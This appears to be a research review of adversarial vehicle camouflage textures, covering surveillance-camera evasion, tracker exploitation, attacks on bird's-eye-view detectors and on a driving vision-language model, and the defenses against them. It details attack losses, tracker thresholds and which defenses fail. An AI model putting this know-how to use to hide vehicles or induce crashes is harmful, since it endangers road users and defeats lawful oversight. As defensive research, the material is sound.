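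The camera stopped triggering only after the Yaris's windows were covered. A driver who can't see out of the side windows can't safely change lanes or cross a junction, and traffic rules generally require a clear view, so the version of the wrap that worked is the hardest to use on public roads. Cluley notes that Swearingen's design leaves the license plate uncovered because hiding it is illegal. It is still unclear whether lawmakers or courts will treat a bodywork pattern made to fool surveillance software as an offence in itself.

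The wrap also makes the car much easier for people to recognize. Carscoops jokes that anyone could pick the Yaris out of a million cars. If software does detect the car, the wrap also gives it distinctive details to record. Motor1's *Woman Notices Flock Cameras. Then She Does Something Drastic* quotes Flock's product page, which lists make, color and body type among the details its cameras capture. Flock says its system can also identify a vehicle by its decals.

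A driver who wants to avoid tracking needs the wrap to work almost every time. If it hides the car from each camera 90% of the time and the cameras' errors are independent, a trip past 20 cameras has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of at least one detection. Because the plate stays readable, one detection can be enough to connect the pattern to the car's registration.

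## Effects on complete perception systems, and defenses

Nearly all published scores for car textures are based on single images, but driving systems combine information from many images. Tracking software links the detected boxes from successive frames into a track of each car, and the planner uses these tracks to steer and brake. Most driving systems also have several cameras, and many add radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A wrap changes a car's color but not its shape or position, so radar and lidar should still detect an obstacle.

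### How a tracker treats missed boxes

*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual tracker design. The tracker predicts where each known car will be in the next frame, then matches new boxes to the predictions by overlap. To filter out false alarms, it opens a track only after an object is detected in *H* consecutive frames. It deletes the track only after *R* consecutive frames without a matching box. A commonly recommended setting is 0.2 seconds for *H* and two seconds for *R*, or 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames per second. If frames are independent, an attack that works in 98% of them has only a 30% chance (0.98⁶⁰) of working in every frame of a given 60-frame stretch.

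Some systems forget much faster. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, give *H* = 4 and *R* = 6 for Baidu's Apollo driving software, and 3 and 5 for Autoware.AI. With Apollo's setting, a car that already has a track loses it within ten frames only if the detector misses it at least six times in a row. If the detector misses the car in each frame with probability *p*, independently of the other frames, the chance of that is

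$$P=p^{6}+4(1-p)\,p^{6}$$

The first term covers runs of misses that start in the first frame, and the second covers runs that start in frames two to five, each just after a detection. If *p* is 0.7, the result is 0.118 × 2.2, or 26%.

In practice, misses in consecutive frames are unlikely to be independent. At 20 frames per second, ten frames take half a second, in which a vehicle at 50 km/h travels about seven meters, so the camera sees the same door in the same light. In the extreme case, the detector misses the car in all ten frames on 70% of approaches and in none on the other 30%. The per-frame miss rate is still 70%, but the chance of losing the track is also 70%.

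| Per-frame miss rate | Track lost within ten frames, independent misses | Track lost, all-or-nothing misses |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 50% |
| 70% | 26% | 70% |
| 90% | 74% | 90% |

The real chance is probably somewhere in between. If 90% of misses are followed by another miss and the overall miss rate stays at 70%, the chance is 58%. Studies of car textures average over scattered viewpoints, so their scores don't show how the misses cluster.

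The rule for opening tracks helps the attacker because the tracker needs four detections in a row before it starts tracking a new car. If the detector misses the car in 70% of frames, independently, the chance of four in a row is about 4% within ten frames and 28% within sixty. It is therefore easier to keep the tracker from picking up a parked car that is already wrapped when it comes into range than to make it drop a car it is already tracking.

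An attacker can also exploit the tracker's motion predictions to hide a car. Jia and colleagues designed a patch for the back of a car that erases the real box and creates another slightly to one side. The tracker matches the false box to the car and infers that the car is moving sideways. When the true box returns, it no longer fits the prediction, so the real car stays untracked for another *H* frames. Attacking three consecutive frames this way succeeded nearly every time in 20 driving clips, while erasing the box alone succeeded at most 25% of the time. They added their patches to recorded video, and nobody seems to have optimized a full-coverage texture for the same purpose. *Adversarial Tracking* (2026) also argues for evaluating attacks at the tracking level, because altered camera images can break tracks into fragments and create false ones.

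### Whether the vehicle brakes

In a closed-loop test, a simulated vehicle drives using its own perception, so a missed obstacle can make it stop late or crash. No closed-loop test of a car in full-coverage camouflage appears to exist. The closest tests use stop signs and pedestrians.

Wang, Luo and colleagues printed published stop-sign attacks at full size and filmed them from 45 to 4 meters away. They ran the detectors on the videos, then made a simulated vehicle fail to detect its stop sign at the measured rates. The vehicle used a standard tracker and Apollo's planner, and drove at 25 to 35 mph. The strongest attack fooled its detector in 71.2% of frames overall, but the vehicle stopped correctly in every run.

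The attacks worked mainly at long range. At 30 mph the vehicle needed about 15 meters to stop, and one detector still found the attacked sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 meters, which gave the system ample time to start tracking it. When Wang, Luo and colleagues re-optimized the attacks for the distances at which detection affects braking, violations rose by around 70 percentage points on average. Patterned T-shirts on pedestrians led to collisions in 47% of runs with the original design and 82% after the same re-optimization.

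The simulated vehicle missed the sign at random in each frame, independently of the other frames in the same stretch of road. The ten-frame example suggests that attacks would be more dangerous if the misses came in consecutive frames, so the zero violations are less reassuring than they appear.

The point about distance also applies to car textures. A vehicle at 50 km/h needs about 16 meters to stop when braking hard at 6 m/s² and 28 meters when braking gently at 3.4 m/s², the two rates in the stop-sign study. ACTIVE and gradient calibration ran their main CARLA tests at 5 to 15 meters, where a vehicle at that speed could no longer brake in time to avoid a stopped car. Their results are relevant to slow traffic and surveillance, but not very relevant to crashes at city speed.

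Other closed-loop tests have used different objects. Romano Martinez, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles*, changed the texture of a stop sign in CARLA, which delayed the vehicle's automatic braking. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) puts patterned shirts on CARLA pedestrians and records both what the driving agent detects and whether the car stops completely. The same protocol would also work for a parked car with an ACTIVE or RAUCA texture, and CARLA already includes the vehicles.

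A texture might also cause a crash without hiding the car. *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a full-surface texture that makes a network estimating depth from a single camera image misjudge the distance to the car. Detecting a car 20 meters away is little help if the system estimates that it is 40 meters away.

### One overhead map from six cameras

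Many recent driving systems combine features from all their cameras into a single overhead grid, called a bird's-eye view (BEV). Other networks use this grid to draw 3D boxes or mark which areas contain vehicles. The cameras point in different directions, so a nearby car usually appears in only one or two of them. Merging the views therefore doesn't provide an independent check from every camera on whether the car is there.

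The attack that Lyu and colleagues published in October 2026, called BEVCA, targets the grid. Its black-box attacker knows only that the victim builds such a grid. While computing the texture, the attacker uses CARLA to render each scene twice from all six cameras, once with the textured car and once without it. A surrogate network, BEVFormer-base, converts both sets of images into grids, *B*<sub>adv</sub> and *B*<sub>no</sub>. The attack then minimizes the average difference between them near the car:

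$$L_{adv}=\frac{\sum_i M_i\,\lvert B_{adv,i}-B_{no,i}\rvert}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}\big(M_i\,\lvert B_{adv,i}-B_{no,i}\rvert\neq 0\big)}$$

The mask *M* keeps only grid cells within 15 meters and 15 degrees of the car's position, as measured from the camera vehicle. As the loss falls, the grid with the car becomes more like the grid for an empty road. PhyCamo uses a similar idea on single images.

The mask is essential because the car fills only about 3% of the grid, and irrelevant differences elsewhere would otherwise dominate the gradient. BEVFormer-base's AP was 0.618 with plain paint, 0.612 with the unmasked attack, 0.564 with a direct attack on the detection scores, and 0.191 with the masked attack.

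The next table gives AP, based on the distance between predicted and true centers, for the five 3D detectors, and IoU for the three networks that mark vehicle areas on the map.

| Network | Plain paint | ACTIVE | CNCA | BEVCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-base (surrogate) | 0.618 | 0.559 | 0.567 | 0.191 |
| BEVFormer-small | 0.721 | 0.664 | 0.626 | 0.285 |
| BEVFormer-tiny | 0.514 | 0.433 | 0.404 | 0.381 |
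| BEVFormer-base, joint segmentation | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.634 | 0.329 |
| BEVFormer-small, joint segmentation | 0.634 | 0.588 | 0.523 | 0.331 |
| Lift-Splat-Shoot (map) | 0.509 | 0.367 | 0.306 | 0.253 |
| Cross-View Transformer (map) | 0.609 | 0.481 | 0.401 | 0.307 |
| SinBEVT (map) | 0.570 | 0.436 | 0.360 | 0.273 |

ACTIVE's texture cuts YOLOv3's score by 78% in its own study but lowers BEVFormer-base's by only 10%. Textures made against ordinary detectors therefore transfer poorly to this kind of system. The comparison favors BEVCA somewhat, because Lyu and colleagues used the published textures without optimizing them again.

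All four unseen 3D detectors are variants of the surrogate, and on the smallest of them BEVCA barely beats CNCA. The map networks are better evidence of transfer, since they have different designs and BEVCA roughly halves their scores. The effect also varies a lot with viewing direction and distance. Across six directions and four distances, BEVFormer-base's AP ranged from 0.001 to 0.641, and the highest value is above the model's average for the plain car.

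In the full-size trial, the team photographed an Audi from a platform with six cameras. For each network, the table shows how many cars it detected in plain paint but missed after the change.

| Cars missed (%) | CNCA | BEVCA |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-base (surrogate) | 30.0 | 49.6 |
| BEVFormer-small | 29.5 | 47.0 |
| BEVDet-R50 | 42.8 | 64.4 |
| BEVDet-R50-CBGS | 35.0 | 42.1 |

BEVDet builds its grid differently from BEVFormer, so its results are good evidence of transfer. But CNCA's texture, which hardly affected BEVFormer-base in simulation, also hid the real car from it 30% of the time. Any strange wrap might do the same, and a test with a random pattern would have shown whether it does.

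A detection counted only if its IoU with the true box was at least 0.5. If the researchers measured overlap from above, a box for a car 1.9 meters wide would count as a miss if it were 65 centimeters too far to one side. A planner would still brake for most such boxes, so the share of dangerous errors may be smaller than it appears from the table.

### Vision-language models

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, which answers questions about camera images in words and can propose a maneuver. In *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Kong, Yu and colleagues (2025) attacked one such model, Dolphins, with a texture covering the whole car.

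The attack's loss targets the image encoder and the projector, the layer that translates image features into a form the language model can use, rather than the model's words, which depend on the question. It increases the difference between the features of a scene with the plain car and those of the same scene with the textured car. The team optimized the texture on 6,000 CARLA images and drew three times as many from the lowest camera angle, 22.5 degrees, because the attack kept failing there.

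| Attack success rate (%) | Random texture | FCA | RAUCA | Universal Camouflage Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0 | 26 | 14 | 78 |
| Prediction | 0 | 24 | 40 | 56 |
| Perception | 0 | 4 | 18 | 28 |

The attack changed planning answers far more often than perception answers, so it probably doesn't work mainly by hiding the car. The success rate fell from 78% at 5 meters to 56% at 10 meters, which suggests the main planning figure comes from close range.

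Two other measures compare the answers with reference texts. The plain car gets a perfect score on both, so the references are probably the model's own earlier answers. A lower score would then mean a different answer, not necessarily a worse one. A random texture alone lowered the word-similarity score from 1.00 to 0.60, and the attack lowered it to 0.41.

All the tests were in simulation. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that the attack still works mainly when the attacker has access to the model's internals. At a distance of 10 meters, even the lowest camera was nearly four meters above the car, so the results don't cover the view through a windshield.

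### Cars labeled as road

A planner can use a segmentation network's labels to find free space. If the network labels a car's pixels as road, the planner may treat that space as free, which is worse than having no bounding box there.

Suryanto's team tested ACTIVE's tile on a second design, Axial-DeepLab, and on the network trained on both COCO and Cityscapes. The networks often labeled the car as road or ignored it.

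| Car pixels labeled correctly (%) | Plain | Random | Ordinary camouflage | DTA | ACTIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaX-DeepLab, Cityscapes | 90.7 | 78.2 | 50.2 | 31.5 | 17.5 |
| Axial-DeepLab, Cityscapes | 92.8 | 88.2 | 74.8 | 55.7 | 32.0 |
| MaX-DeepLab, COCO | 89.8 | 81.7 | 64.1 | 32.9 | 23.5 |

The evaluation excluded high camera angles because Cityscapes contains only street-level images. This makes the drops more impressive, because these textures usually work worst from low angles. But on the Cityscapes version of MaX-DeepLab, unoptimized ordinary camouflage had more than half the effect of ACTIVE.

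### Training on textured cars

A defense is much more likely to look effective if the attacker doesn't know about it. An adaptive attacker includes the defense in the optimization and computes a new pattern to get around it. Only some defenses have been tested against adaptive attackers.

| Defense | Test on full-coverage car textures | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Training on textured cars | Yes, in simulation | No |
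| Adversarial training with fresh attacks | No, only clothing and patches | Yes |
| Blurring or compressing the image | Yes, in simulation | No |
| Finding and blurring suspicious regions | No, only clothing and patches | Yes |
| Checking for wheels or windows | No published test found | None |
| Cross-checking with lidar | No, only patches and a reshaped object | Yes |

The simplest defense is to add cars with the adversarial texture to the training data. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned their networks on 500 samples of the BEVCA car, with camera settings different from those in the test. BEVFormer-base's AP on the textured car rose from 0.191 to 0.615, almost its score for plain paint, while BEVFormer-tiny's rose only from 0.381 to 0.416.

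Part of the gain may be unrelated to the attack. After the extra training, Lift-Splat-Shoot rose to 0.614 on the textured car, well above the 0.509 it scored on plain paint beforehand. The networks had been trained on real footage and only 500 CARLA samples, so training on more CARLA images probably helped by itself. The study gives no scores for plain cars after the training.

More importantly, the networks were tested on the same texture they were trained on. An attacker could run BEVCA again on the retrained network, but nobody reports how well that would work. The defender can adapt faster, because a camera maker can update its software overnight while the attacker has to print another wrap.

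### Adversarial training

Yan and Yin describe adversarial training as a contest within training. At every step, the program computes a new attack on the current network, then adjusts the network to resist it. The network therefore has to withstand attacks in general rather than one known pattern.

Full-coverage textures are difficult to defend against because an unrestricted attack over the whole object can erase all the information in it. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that doubling the size of the patch in training greatly reduced the network's robustness. Their method instead combines a strong attack on a small area with faint adversarial noise over the whole image, at most 4/255 of the brightness range per pixel. To choose the small area, it picks a random square inside each object's box, divides it into smaller squares and selects the half with the largest gradients.

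A Faster R-CNN detector trained this way kept an AP of 60.2% and 56.4% on people wearing two kinds of adversarial clothing, even when the attacker adapted. Like car wraps, the clothing patterns cover most of the target, so the result is promising for cars. But a car is rigid, and its wrap is one continuous pattern optimized in 3D, so the defense may not work as well on cars.

Certified smoothing goes further and gives a mathematical guarantee. In the version that Yan and Yin describe, a classifier labels many copies of an image with random noise added and returns the most common answer. No change smaller than a radius *r* can alter that answer, where

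$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Here *σ* is the strength of the noise, *p<sub>A</sub>* and *p<sub>B</sub>* are the shares of the two most common answers, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into standard deviations. With a noise strength of 0.25 and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.32. A texture that changes each color value by 0.3 over 40,000 pixels has a size of about 104 on the same scale. That is more than 300 times the radius, so the guarantee does not cover it.

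### Cleaning the input image

Image cleaning is meant to remove the pattern before the image reaches the detector. Lyu and colleagues tested ordinary blurring and JPEG compression against BEVCA, using a texture that the attacker had not adapted to these defenses.

| BEVFormer-base AP | Plain paint | BEVCA |
|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 0.618 | 0.191 |
| Mild blur (σ = 1) | 0.614 | 0.165 |
| Strong blur (σ = 2) | 0.612 | 0.283 |
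| Light JPEG compression (quality 75) | 0.615 | 0.150 |
| Heavy JPEG compression (quality 25) | 0.620 | 0.113 |

Strong blur weakened the attack slightly, but compression made it stronger. The paper's discussion nevertheless lists severe compression among the defenses that weaken the attack. The smoothness penalty gives the texture large patches of color, which survive compression better than fine detail. Compression may therefore remove more of the car's own visual cues than of the adversarial pattern.

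Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, try to locate the adversarial pattern before blurring it. They use a wavelet transform, which measures how sharply neighboring areas of an image differ at several scales. For example, two neighboring pixels in a row with brightness 0.8 and 0.2 give a value of 0.42, and two equal pixels give zero. The method blurs regions where these values are unusually high at any scale, then passes the image to an adversarially trained detector.

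Against adaptive attackers who used patches and clothing textures on people, the combination improved AP by 21.73 percentage points over earlier defenses. According to the same study, researchers had tested earlier defenses of this type only on patches.

Full-coverage camouflage is a difficult case for any such filter. After the filter blurs a patch on a person's chest, the detector can still use the head, arms and legs. On a wrapped car, it could blur most of the body. The outline, wheels and windows might be enough for detection, but nobody has tested this on cars.

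### Checking for wheels and windows

Most wraps leave the wheels and windows bare, so a separate detector could look for those parts. It could report a probable vehicle whenever it found, for example, two wheels at the right spacing and the main detector had drawn no car box around them. Building it would not require knowing the pattern.

No published study appears to have tested this defense on car textures. It should work best with cameras at road level, and less well with cameras on high poles or when other cars block the view. An adaptive attacker could try to disguise the parts as well. The Toyota in the Flock camera trial escaped detection only after its owner covered the windows, so an attacker may be willing to do the same. Patterned wheel covers would be easier, although the tires would remain visible.

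### Cross-checking with other sensors

Lidar should be the strongest check, because it still measures a wrapped car's distance and shape correctly. Its protection depends largely on how the system combines the sensors. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) describes attacks designed for networks that merge camera and lidar data. A patch that affects only the camera could make some of these networks miss a vehicle, although lidar supplies most of the 3D information. This tests the networks against an adaptive attacker, but with patches rather than a full texture.

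A system that processes each sensor's data separately would be harder to fool. If lidar detects a car-sized solid object in the lane, the planner can brake without identifying the object, regardless of the camera network's output. But this rule may cause needless braking, because spray and exhaust fumes can reflect laser pulses.

To fool both camera and lidar, an attacker may have to change the object's shape. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) did this with a specially shaped traffic cone. In a closed-loop test, a simulated vehicle running Apollo at 30 km/h hit the cone in all 100 runs but always stopped for a normal cone. A vinyl wrap can't reshape a car, so the result is not evidence that a texture could defeat lidar. Roadside surveillance cameras, though, usually have no lidar to cross-check their detections.
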